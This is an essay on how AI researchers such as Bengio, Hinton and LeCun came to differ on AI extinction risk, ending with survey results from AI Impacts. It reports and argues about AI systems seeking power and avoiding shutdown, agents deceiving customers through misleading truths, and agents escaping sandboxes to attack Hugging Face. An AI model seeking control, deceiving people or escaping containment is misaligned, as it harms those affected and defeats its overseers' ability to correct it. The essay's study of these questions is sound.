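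In *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview with Lovely, Bengio confirmed that Krueger had been "very concerned" as a student and said that he himself "didn't really pay too much attention". He said existential risk "was not a subject" in machine learning and guessed that about 0.1% of the field used to think about it. This confirms the core of Krueger's account, that the field neglected the question. We have mainly Krueger's word for the open mockery, which he says he met from virtually everyone he spoke to. The same is true of his later testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction was a "taboo topic" and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

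Stuart Russell gave a second account, covering the wider field, but he was not neutral, since he was campaigning on the same side. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he wrote that researchers had put a great deal of effort into "various forms of denial". He had read or heard dozens of arguments that he thought hardly worth refuting, including that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, and that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have. He did not name the well-known researchers who made these arguments, and he was choosing the worst examples, so his article is evidence that bad arguments circulated among experts, but not of how typical they were.

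### Who counted as an expert

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term boundary-work for the way scientists draw the line between people who may speak for a science and those who may not. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science as practical and grounded in experiment when arguing against the clergy, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when distinguishing scientists from engineers. Both descriptions were partly true, and Tyndall used whichever one excluded the group in question.

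The standard for who counted as an expert shifted in much the same way for people who warned about AI. Hawking didn't meet it because he was a physicist. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (May 2015) noted that none of Hawking, Musk and Gates was an AI researcher and asked what "actual AI researchers" thought. Popular Science's article on Gates referred to "genuine A.I. researchers" and chose its experts for their work in machine learning and deep learning. Bostrom was a philosopher, and Krueger says many researchers dismissed his book as "philosophy", as if that settled whether its arguments were sound.

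Russell was harder to exclude because he had co-written the field's main textbook. Krueger says that people around him wrote Russell off as a "GOFAI" researcher. GOFAI stands for "good old-fashioned AI", the older approach in which programmers wrote rules and logic by hand. Krueger is the only source for this, and Russell does not mention it in his article. If it happened, working on AI was no longer enough, and a critic had to work on the right kind of AI. The label was also a poor reason to ignore Russell, because his argument was about machines that pursue a fixed objective, and a machine can do that whether it learned how or follows rules that somebody wrote.

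Asking about expertise is sometimes fair. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, a study of prestigious commentators on AI between 2014 and 2018, Galanos (2019) called their expertise in other fields undeniable but their knowledge of AI questionable. Researchers had some reason to complain when physicists and entrepreneurs dominated the news about their subject. The complaint becomes unfair boundary-work when people apply it only to their opponents. Anyone who dismissed Hawking because he was not an AI researcher should also have dismissed the psychologist Steven Pinker and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who were not AI researchers either and who argued in public that fears about AI were misplaced.

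### Science fiction, hype and a method that had started to work

Remarks like Bengio's about science fiction were common. In September 2016 *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report by a panel of experts, stated that "unlike in the movies" superhuman robots were not on the horizon and were probably not even possible. Russell complained that the panel gave no argument for this. The comparison with films let readers dismiss such robots as fiction without an argument. Hawking and his co-authors had made this easy by tying their article warning about AI to a Hollywood film.

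Presentation seems to have mattered a good deal. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) compared *Superintelligence*, an "unabashedly weird book" by a philosopher, with Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which had many of the same ideas but began with social media and self-driving cars. The reviewer could imagine his mother nodding along to Russell's book. It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the examples and how much from the author's job.

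Researchers also had bad memories of hype, which had led to several AI "winters", when funding and trust collapsed after the field promised more than it delivered. Krueger, in the 2023 New Scientist article *Facing ai extinction*, argued that after several such cycles most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks, such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, also found wariness about past winters, but among specialists in symbolic AI, the tradition of rules and logic, rather than among the connectionists, who study neural networks.

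Bengio, a connectionist, had similar worries. He told Popular Science that "fear-mongering" might put off investors and students, and he also worried that "crazy people" who believed the claims might attack researchers. Someone with these worries would see a prediction that AI will destroy the world as another exaggeration of what AI can do, like those in company advertisements, and would expect researchers to take the blame when nothing happened.

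Bengio's field had also waited a long time for success. He told ACM, the computing society, that when he started out in the 1980s nobody else at his university was interested in neural networks. As late as 2009, Krueger attended a short lecture on them that ended by repeating the conventional wisdom that they did not work. In 2012 Hinton's team used a neural network to win the leading image-recognition competition. Krueger thinks that researchers who had just been vindicated did not want to hear that their success might be bad news.

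That is a guess about other people's motives, but Bengio later said something similar about himself. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he wrote that most people want to see their work as good, that it is painful to think it might be greatly destructive, and that human nature leads people to brush such thoughts aside. He had by then changed his mind about the danger, so he was explaining what he believed was a past mistake, and he may have invented a motive rather than remembered one.

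### Why it was easy to laugh

A student who laughed at Krueger's answer risked very little. If Bengio's guess that 0.1% of researchers were worried is roughly right, and they were spread evenly, about nine in ten departments of a hundred people would have had none, so nobody present was likely to take offence or ask the student to justify himself. A student who said that Krueger might have a point would have had to defend a claim about the end of the world, probably without having read anything about it. Some people may keep quiet because they are unsure, and everyone else will take their silence as agreement.

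This could also explain why clever people used arguments as weak as the one about calculators. Reviewers would harshly criticise such an argument in a paper about image recognition, but nobody bothers to challenge it at a conference dinner where everyone already agrees with the conclusion. Worries about AI remained easy to ridicule for a long time. In his New Scientist article, Krueger recalled that in 2023 the White House press secretary could not suppress her laughter when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone.

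### Safety research becomes respectable

The mood in machine learning had changed by 2016. In a comment posted around that time on the forum post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (V_V, 2016), Krueger reported "tremendous progress" in the field's attitude to existential risk. He wrote that he had spoken to Bengio about it several times and that Bengio, LeCun and Andrew Ng had all changed their views. He has since given a similar account, saying that Bengio went quite quickly from treating the concern as nonsense to calling it valid and worth the time of a few people, though less pressing than other problems.

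In 2016 researchers held the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine learning conference, and a group that included staff from Google and OpenAI published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or stop looking for mess if its designer rewards it for seeing none. Researchers could recognise these faults and start work on fixing them without believing in superintelligence. The paper gave safety research what machine learning researchers expect of a topic, such as definitions and possible experiments.

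Krueger found that people now treated his work with respect, but that this achieved little. At conferences he would tell strangers that he worked on AI safety and, if they asked, explain that this meant stopping AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that this was cool and name their own speciality, such as computer vision. If he asked whether they were worried, they would say that they mostly just thought about their own research. Krueger felt as if people took him for a member of a cult and wanted to change the subject politely.

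Krueger could answer the earlier arguments, such as Bengio's remark about whales, but "that's cool" made no claim he could dispute. The reply may have been innocent, since researchers at conferences are often politely uninterested in each other's work. But if Krueger was right, his subject concerned what the stranger was helping to build, and the stranger could go home without having considered that.

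### The quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics

As the subject became respectable, a different objection grew. Krueger recalls growing concern around 2016 that talk of superintelligence distracted people from harms AI was already causing. He gives the example of *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a newspaper article about discrimination by algorithms. He traces the rift between "AI safety" and "AI ethics" to this period. "AI safety" came to mean the control of future systems, while "AI ethics" came to mean bias, surveillance and other present harms. Krueger blames the rift on zero-sum thinking, but he belongs to the safety camp and is not a neutral judge.

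The ethics side had a reasonable argument. Newspapers have limited space, governments have limited time, and a defendant whom a faulty program labels as dangerous needs help now. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review of Russell's book in Physics Today, complained that too many people were writing about superintelligence rather than "more pressing issues such as algorithmic injustice". This is a stronger objection to press coverage than to research. If about one researcher in a thousand was thinking about existential risk, moving them all to work on bias would hardly have helped its victims.

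People on the safety side could be just as dismissive. The Slate Star Codex review that praised Russell for answering bad arguments with contempt also mocked the "near-infinite" press attention to algorithmic bias. It argued that the best-known examples mostly showed that no system, human or machine, can satisfy conflicting definitions of fairness at once.

The two camps had more in common than this suggests. Russell attributes the same fault to a social media program that manipulates its users to maximise clicks and a superintelligent machine that resists being switched off, because each pursues an objective that leaves out something people care about. Bengio worked on discrimination and the regulation of AI for years before he worried about extinction, and he told Lovely that there was no need to choose between ethics and safety.

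### What the researchers could say in their defence

Researchers had heard many failed predictions. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) notes that people in the field had tended to make strong claims and bold predictions since its early days. Anyone who has watched "human-level AI in twenty years" fail several times is right to think the next such prediction less likely. But insiders made most of these predictions, so the failures are also a reason to distrust an insider who says that the danger is centuries away. In a survey described in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), the most-cited AI scientists strongly expected machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person to arrive this century, though they thought it very hard to say when.

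Outsiders had been wrong too. Popular Science recalled the public's fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the planet. The physicists who dismissed that fear were right, and an AI researcher in 2014 could reasonably suspect that outsiders were making the same mistake about AI.

Bengio also had no dangerous system to examine. In 2012 he said that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, but that people should ask him again in ten years, according to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024). He later explained that he and his colleagues had expected human-level AI to work quite differently from their own programs, so it was hard to see how anyone could design safety mechanisms for it. This was a good reason to doubt that safety research would be useful in 2014, but not a reason to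 think that human-level AI would be safe.

The researchers' best replies were about how the technology worked. Bart Selman of Cornell, who had contributed to the open letter, told Popular Science that newcomers overestimated how much extra computing power helps with the hardest problems, a point Michael Littman had also made. Interviewed by Knight (2016) for *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Bengio denied that AI might suddenly start improving itself. He said that machine learning was slow and painstaking, that it needed millions of examples, and that a machine improved only "in very specialized ways". He still thought people "ought to be talking about these things", though he worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

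### What the laughter is evidence of

Researchers in Montreal would mostly have reacted the same way even if Hawking, Bostrom and Krueger had been completely wrong. The claims would have sounded just as much like science fiction, deep-learning researchers would have been just as pleased with their new success, and laughing would have been just as easy. Drawing a line between experts and outsiders and being wary of hype had a little more to do with whether the claims were true, since people who do not know a field are more likely to make mistakes about it, and fields with a record of false alarms tend to produce more of them. But researchers would also have reacted in both of these ways to a correct warning from a physicist.

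This limits what anyone can infer from the reaction. Suppose a reader in 2014 thinks there is a 10% chance that the worry is justified, and a 90% chance that researchers would laugh at it whether or not it is. Learning that they laughed should leave her estimate at 10%. If she instead thinks they would be 90% likely to laugh at a mistaken worry but only 60% likely to laugh at a justified one, her estimate should fall only to about 7%, even though a whole field seems to have dismissed the worry.

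By the same reasoning, the mockery doesn't show that Krueger was right. Colleagues rightly laugh at people who claim to have built perpetual motion machines. An explanation of why researchers dismissed an idea can make their agreement weaker evidence against it, particularly if few of them had studied it, but judging whether the idea is true still requires looking at the arguments.

The technical replies are better evidence because they could turn out to be wrong. Bengio told Knight that a machine would understand language when it could read a paragraph and give a reasonable answer to any question about it, and that the field was "still far from that". ChatGPT appeared less than seven years later, and Bengio wrote that its mastery of language was "completely unexpected, for me and many others".

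## Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds and LeCun did not

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. All three had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter in 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, a collection of dated quotations, by mid-2023 Hinton and Bengio were warning that AI might wipe out humanity, while LeCun considered the problem of controlling it "ridiculously overblown". All three understand neural networks about as well as anyone alive, so ignorance of the technology cannot explain their disagreement.

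### What they thought before ChatGPT

Hinton's earlier position is the hardest to establish. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long warned about superintelligence, listed him with nine other established researchers in its reply to a sceptic, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI used the list as evidence that concern about AI safety looked respectable, but the list doesn't include Hinton's reasons or show how worried he was. Hinton recalled in September 2026 that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, according to 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). He seems to have thought the problem was real but that later generations would have to face it.

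Bengio and LeCun were clearer in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with leading AI researchers. Bengio said he was not concerned about the warnings from people like Hawking and Elon Musk, though he thought it was fine for some people to study the question. He called their scenarios unrealistic and "not compatible with how we build AI right now". LeCun said that nobody should worry about a machine escaping human control and trying to take over the world, because the desire to take over has nothing to do with intelligence and is "correlated with testosterone".

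ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind and not LeCun's partly because their objections were different. Bengio's was about the technology of 2018, so better technology could refute it, whereas LeCun's was about the nature of intelligence, and a chatbot would not refute it just by being clever.

Even Stuart Russell, who was already worried, told Ford that AGI still needed several breakthroughs. One was building a machine that understood language well enough to read a chemistry textbook and solve the exam problems for the right reasons. He would not say when this might happen, because he thought such breakthroughs had nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines.

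### What changed Bengio's mind

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by them. He had spent years trying to give deep learning the ability to reason deliberately, and had written papers about what he thought was missing. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he suspected that OpenAI had changed little except to use more computing power and training. He was also working on a method that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

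He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. People had already shown that they could cheaply turn a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

At first Bengio worried mostly about what people would do with AI. In a January 2019 interview with *Nature*, he called the dangers of abuse "very real", according to Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019). O'Brien reported in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (2023) that Bengio's main concern in May 2023 was still that people would use chatbots for cyberattacks, disinformation and attempts to destabilise democracies. Bengio said then that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, but more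 optimistic by temperament.

Since then Bengio has put more weight on the danger from the machines themselves. He compared building machines that are much smarter than people and have goals of preserving themselves to creating a competitor (quoted in Fortune, 2025). On 15 September 2026 he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. He described the destruction of humanity as "one extreme" of what might follow and said that an AI shutting down a banking system would also be very serious. Two months later he gave the warning in the title of CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

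### Why Bengio had not looked earlier

Bengio had heard the case for worrying about AI long before ChatGPT. David Krueger had argued it at length on the Montreal mailing list, and Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. He says he understood Russell's argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for his own career. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and he expected society to enjoy the benefits of AI long before anyone built a dangerous system. He kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

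Bengio gives a more personal explanation in his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He says he did not take the arguments seriously until he thought about his children and his grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He says that love, not fear, made him change direction. TIME reported that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust, and that he compared the experience to learning you had been building a bomb.

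A sceptic could fairly reply that having a grandchild is no evidence that AI is dangerous. But Bengio also had a reason that does not depend on his feelings, because he had come to expect human-level AI sooner. The argument about control was much the same in 2023 as in 2019, when he accepted it and carried on. Someone who believes everything in Russell's book can still leave the problem to others if human-level AI is a century away, but that is much harder to justify if it is ten years away and would affect a child who is alive now. Anyone can examine Bengio's reasons for the earlier date without deciding whether he was too emotional.

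### Hinton's argument about digital minds

Hinton retired from Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75, to speak more freely. O'Brien reports that Hinton had recently changed his view of how well the systems he had spent his life studying could reason. Hinton also had a technical argument that machines would overtake people, which Bengio credits to a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May.

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect each other. Because the network is digital, a company can run thousands of exact copies on different computers, each learning from different data. It can then combine the changes to their weights, so that every copy benefits from what the others learned. People can't share knowledge this way because each brain is wired differently, and copying the strengths of a physicist's neural connections into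 a student's head wouldn't work. The physicist has to explain things in words, and Bengio puts the speed of speech at about 39 bits per second.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes 16 bits to store. Sending them at the rate speech conveys information would take about 13,000 years. A connection that carries 100 billion bits per second would send them in under three minutes.

This comparison makes people look worse than they are. Physicists don't have to transmit their neural connections to teach, because a short sentence can teach a lot to a listener who already knows the subject. Machines have also needed far more examples than people to learn the same thing, as Andrew Ng pointed out in 2015. But Hinton's argument doesn't require machines to be efficient learners. If they can learn as people do at all, copying lets them draw on far more experience than one person could have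 in a lifetime. Bengio concluded from this that human-level AI would quickly become superhuman.

Engineers could copy and combine weights long before 2023, but Hinton changed his mind only that year because the networks had become good enough for this to matter. To explain why a superhuman machine would be dangerous, he relied on a separate argument, instrumental convergence. He said that sooner or later someone would let these systems create their own sub-goals, and that they would quickly find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". They would not need to operate anything physical, because they could manipulate people into doing it.

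### What Hinton means by 10%

On 9 September 2026 the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton if he agreed that AI had more than a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within ten years, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). His much-quoted remark about 10% was a reply to her, so the figure came from her question. He also said it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

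Hinton had used the same number in February 2024, when he told the Financial Times that there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. Taken literally, 10% in ten years is roughly double the yearly risk of 10% in 20. But in a Guardian interview reported in October 2026, he gave 10% to 20% over the coming decades, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. That suggests a lower yearly risk than he had accepted on the BBC a few weeks earlier, though nothing that happened in those weeks explains a fall.

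He probably didn't calculate the number. He told the Guardian that he wasn't making a prediction and wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He said that if someone tells you a car has a 10% chance of rolling over, you don't get in. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had complained that the number wasn't based on science or research. Huang was right, and Hinton has said much the same. But critics who say 1% or zero have no better method, and a rough guess of 10% would be a good reason for caution even if the true figure were several times smaller.

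Hinton's timescale has moved more consistently. He once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now ten or less. 凤凰网科技 noted that he did not explain why he had shortened it so much. That makes this latest change harder to assess than Bengio's in 2023, because Bengio listed what he had seen and what he had concluded from it.

### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun's view of the risk has hardly changed. In 2019 he denied that there was a high risk of "accidentally building existential threats to humanity". When other researchers called for a pause in 2023, he called the idea a new wave of obscurantism and said that governments should regulate products rather than research. He has since left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found the company AMI Labs. In October 2026 he was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather'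 Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

He has two main arguments. The first is about technology. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he told an audience in Paris on 16 September that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence. These models learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text. LeCun thinks a machine also needs a "world model", an internal picture of its surroundings that lets it anticipate what will happen next. A person who sees a glass slide off a table expects it to break, without working out where each splinter will land. LeCun wants machines to anticipate events at that level, and his proposed design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), is meant to learn the world model they would need.

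If LeCun is right, the leading companies are working on the wrong kind of system, and forecasts of superintelligence within a few years are probably wrong too. That would be very good news for anyone who thinks the danger is imminent, but his argument is about when dangerous AI might arrive and which design it might use. AMI Labs is trying to build the more capable kind of machine that he says is missing. If it succeeds, the limits of language models will no longer be a reason for reassurance.

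Bengio gives two more replies in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which he wrote in 2024 after several debates with LeCun. One is that the danger depends on what a system can do and what goals it has, not on whether it "just" predicts the next word. The other is that AI would not need to match every human ability to be dangerous. A system as good as the best AI researchers would be enough, because a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once and set them to work on a better successor.

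In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). That exception is awkward for his position, because much AI research consists of mathematics and software development. A machine that is original only in those fields could be bad at physical tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, and still speed up the invention of machines that can do them.

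### Would an intelligent machine want power?

LeCun's testosterone remark is a joke, but the argument behind it is reasonable. He is right that intelligence alone is no reason to expect a lust for power, since plenty of brilliant people have no wish to run anything. People tend to assume that a very intelligent machine would want to rule because they have seen ambitious humans and other animals fight for rank. Those animals inherited their drives from ancestors who competed for mates and food, and a machine has no such ancestors.

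But instrumental convergence does not depend on a desire for power for its own sake. Hinton's machine seeks control because control helps it achieve its other goals. Bengio explains how this could happen even if a company tries to build a safe system. The company gives the machine a goal and some rules, but it can't write rules that cover everything. If the machine can't easily reach the goal within the rules, it will search for a way to satisfy their wording while defeating their purpose, as a tax lawyer might.

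Suppose a shop tells an AI agent to sell as many mattresses as possible and never to lie. If honest advertising doesn't sell enough of them, the most successful agent will be one that finds statements that are true but misleading. Customers are then deceived, even though the shop didn't ask for a deceptive agent and the agent takes no pleasure in deceiving anyone. Bengio fears that a far more capable agent would likewise follow the wording of the instruction "let people switch you off" while defeating its purpose.

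Some evidence supports this. The Los Angeles Times reported that researchers had found tendencies in AI systems to seek power, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. That counts against any claim that such behaviour requires testosterone, though engineers may still be able to train the tendencies away.

LeCun thinks that people can manage the problem as they have managed others. He has compared AI to early jetliners, which lost wings, and early cars, which had no seat belts. In Seoul he said that, with proper safety standards, building AI would be safer than building jets. He also said there that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no machine will suddenly become powerful enough to dominate humanity.

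LeCun and Bengio each saw the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 as support for his own view. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI's sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents totally preventable. Bengio saw the attack as a warning about agents that can get through security barriers and enter any company. But LeCun's explanation is close to Bengio's theory, because by his account the agents broke into another company while pursuing a goal that people had given them, with no desire to dominate anyone.

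Their underlying disagreement is about whether people will be able to learn from failures like this one. The comparison with jets works because people are still around after a crash to investigate it and make the next aircraft safer. Hinton told the Guardian that if AI takes over, humanity gets no second chance. The July attack fits LeCun's view better so far, because it was serious, but OpenAI survived it and engineers could study it. But the Los Angeles Times reported a sharp rise in loss-of-control incidents during 2026, so companies were getting plenty of warnings and still not preventing the next failure.

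LeCun and Bengio disagree much less about today's systems than about future ones. LeCun said in Seoul that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. According to International Business Times Australia, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, also found that the systems now in use can't take control of humanity. Headlines that contrast LeCun's "zero concerns" with Bengio's "huge dangers" leave out that Bengio is mostly talking about what companies will build next.

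### The 2023 statement and the warnings of September 2026

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction on 30 May 2023. Hundreds of people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, more than 100 professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LeCun did not. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman also signed, although journalists had quoted both in 2015 to calm fears about AI. They may not have changed their minds, since both already supported safety research.

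The warnings of September 2026 were much less cautious. Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned on 8 September after three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press expressed fear in private.

Evan Hubinger, who kept his job at Anthropic, agreed with him in public. He gave his estimate of more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He thought present chatbots posed little risk of extinction. He worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems began improving themselves, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

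Paul Christiano, who warned the same week of a catastrophic loss of control, had worked on the problem the longest. Chivers notes that Christiano and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the influential 2016 paper with the cleaning robot.

Reuters also reported on Palisade Research's interviews with laboratory employees. In the same month Hinton and Bengio published a paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. So people who run rival laboratories were willing to write with the two best-known academic critics of the race between them. Hinton and Bengio do not work for an AI company, so their warnings are harder to dismiss as marketing, which is how some commentators dismiss warnings from companies.

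Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote that at Anthropic "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If this is true, one explanation is that senior people see more of what the systems can do. Another is that Anthropic was founded partly by people who were already worried, so it would have worried people at the top whatever its systems can do. The Los Angeles Times reports that the debate about superhuman AI was one reason its founders left OpenAI. Marks was also giving his impression of one company, so his remark isn't evidence that concern rises with seniority at OpenAI or Google, let alone in universities.

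### Who is missing from the lists

Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley and a pioneer of machine learning, is as eminent as most of the people who signed. The journal Science once described him as the most influential computer scientist. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" was a science-fiction term and that it was very harmful for the subject to dominate public debate. He said that researchers did not share Coxon's fear and that he found it instead among young people at Silicon Valley companies, many of whom came from the humanities and did no engineering.

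That description doesn't fit Coxon, who worked on training the models, and it fits Hinton even less. It works like the complaint that Hawking was only a physicist. Jordan makes a stronger point when he says that the researchers he meets aren't worried, but, like Marks, he is describing the people he happens to know.

Aidan Gomez co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. In 2023 he called the fears "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do, O'Brien reports. Hinton had invested in the AI company Gomez runs, so they disagreed about the danger despite a shared financial interest. Margaret Mitchell, who used to help lead Google's work on AI ethics, was angry that Hinton had not spoken up at Google about the harm AI was already doing to marginalised people. She thought he was skipping over it to worry about something further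 off.

Gomez and Mitchell are both missing from the list of signatures, though Gomez thought the danger was imaginary and Mitchell thought other dangers were more urgent. People may also be missing because they were never asked, because their employers would object or because they dislike open letters. The signatories don't all agree with each other either. Gary Marcus of New York University signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but in 2018 he had said he was not very worried about AI systems "independently wanting to eat us for breakfast" and was more concerned about cybersecurity.

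More than 100 AI professors is an impressive count, but like Scott Alexander's 2015 list, it can't show how common the worry is. AI Impacts warns of "strong selection bias" in its own collection of quotations, both in who gets quoted and in which of their statements get chosen.

The share of top researchers who are worried can also depend on how eminence is measured. Two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are worried, while Bengio wrote in 2024 that the three most cited experts in AI all were. Either way, three people are too few to support conclusions about a whole field.

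### How their reasons have held up

Bengio's old reason for dismissing the danger has held up poorly. In 2018 he said the scenarios were incompatible with how people built AI. Eight years later, agents built with deep learning attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The attack was far less serious than extinction, but he was right to give up his objection. Russell's expectation about language has also held up poorly, since models became fluent largely because companies used bigger datasets and more computing power, which he had said were irrelevant.

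Bengio's newer forecast of 5 to 20 years will take longer to check, since the range runs from 2028 to 2043. If AI still can't do what a competent person can in 2043, the forecast that changed his mind will have been wrong.

LeCun has also made claims that events could refute. He will have been wrong to call language models a dead end if they begin to design much better successors with little human help. If they instead stall on tasks that require an understanding of the physical world, and machines built on his principles perform better, he will have been right about the technology. Neither result would show whether people can control whichever kind of machine succeeds.

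Hinton and Bengio outnumber LeCun, but their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to two, because Bengio relied partly on Hinton's argument about digital copies and both were reacting to the same chatbots. All three can explain how ChatGPT works, but they are guessing when they judge whether people could control a far more capable machine, since none of them has seen one.

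## Two surveys of AI researchers with opposite headlines

Scott Alexander's list and the 2023 statement on extinction show that some eminent researchers worry about AI. Finding out how common the worry is requires surveying researchers who weren't chosen for their opinions. Two large surveys have done this, and their results support opposite headlines. In December 2024, about half of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, according to Portfolio. A few months earlier, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) had asked 4,260 researchers what worried them most about AI, and about 3% named existential risk.

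### Whom AI Impacts asks

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. The team collected about 21,800 names from papers published the previous year at five conferences and in one journal, and found email addresses for 92% of them. It emailed each person an invitation that described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". A small trial had shown that more people replied if offered $50, so the team offered everybody the money. In total, 2,778 people took part, 15% of those with a working address.

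Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses for the December 2024 round and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. After the team removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the respondents had answered before the attack on Hugging Face and that month's warnings.

Most of these respondents are ordinary researchers. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their main area of AI for five years. A few were well known. The participants who agreed to be thanked by name in Grace and colleagues' paper include Yoshua Bengio, Bart Selman and Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Each counted as one respondent among 2,778, so the results mainly show what typical researchers think and reveal very little about the views of leading ones.

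### The question about extinction

In 2016, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a median of 5% for the worst outcome.

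That question left it unclear what "extremely bad" covered, so later rounds also asked directly about extinction. Each respondent saw one version of the direct question, chosen at random. These were the results in 2023:

| What the respondent gave a probability for | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
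| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row is odd because people who read about losing control of an advanced AI gave a higher median answer than people who read the general question, as also happened in 2022. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways put together. A researcher who saw both versions would probably notice the problem, but nobody saw both. This is a framing effect, a change in the answers caused by the wording of the question. Perhaps a disaster is easier to believe in when the question mentions how it would happen.

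The general version gives the best comparison over time, though in 2016 only the question about "extremely bad" outcomes existed:

| Round | Respondents | Median risk | Mean risk | Even chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | not comparable | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 15.7% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 16.2% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 18.3% | 2042 |

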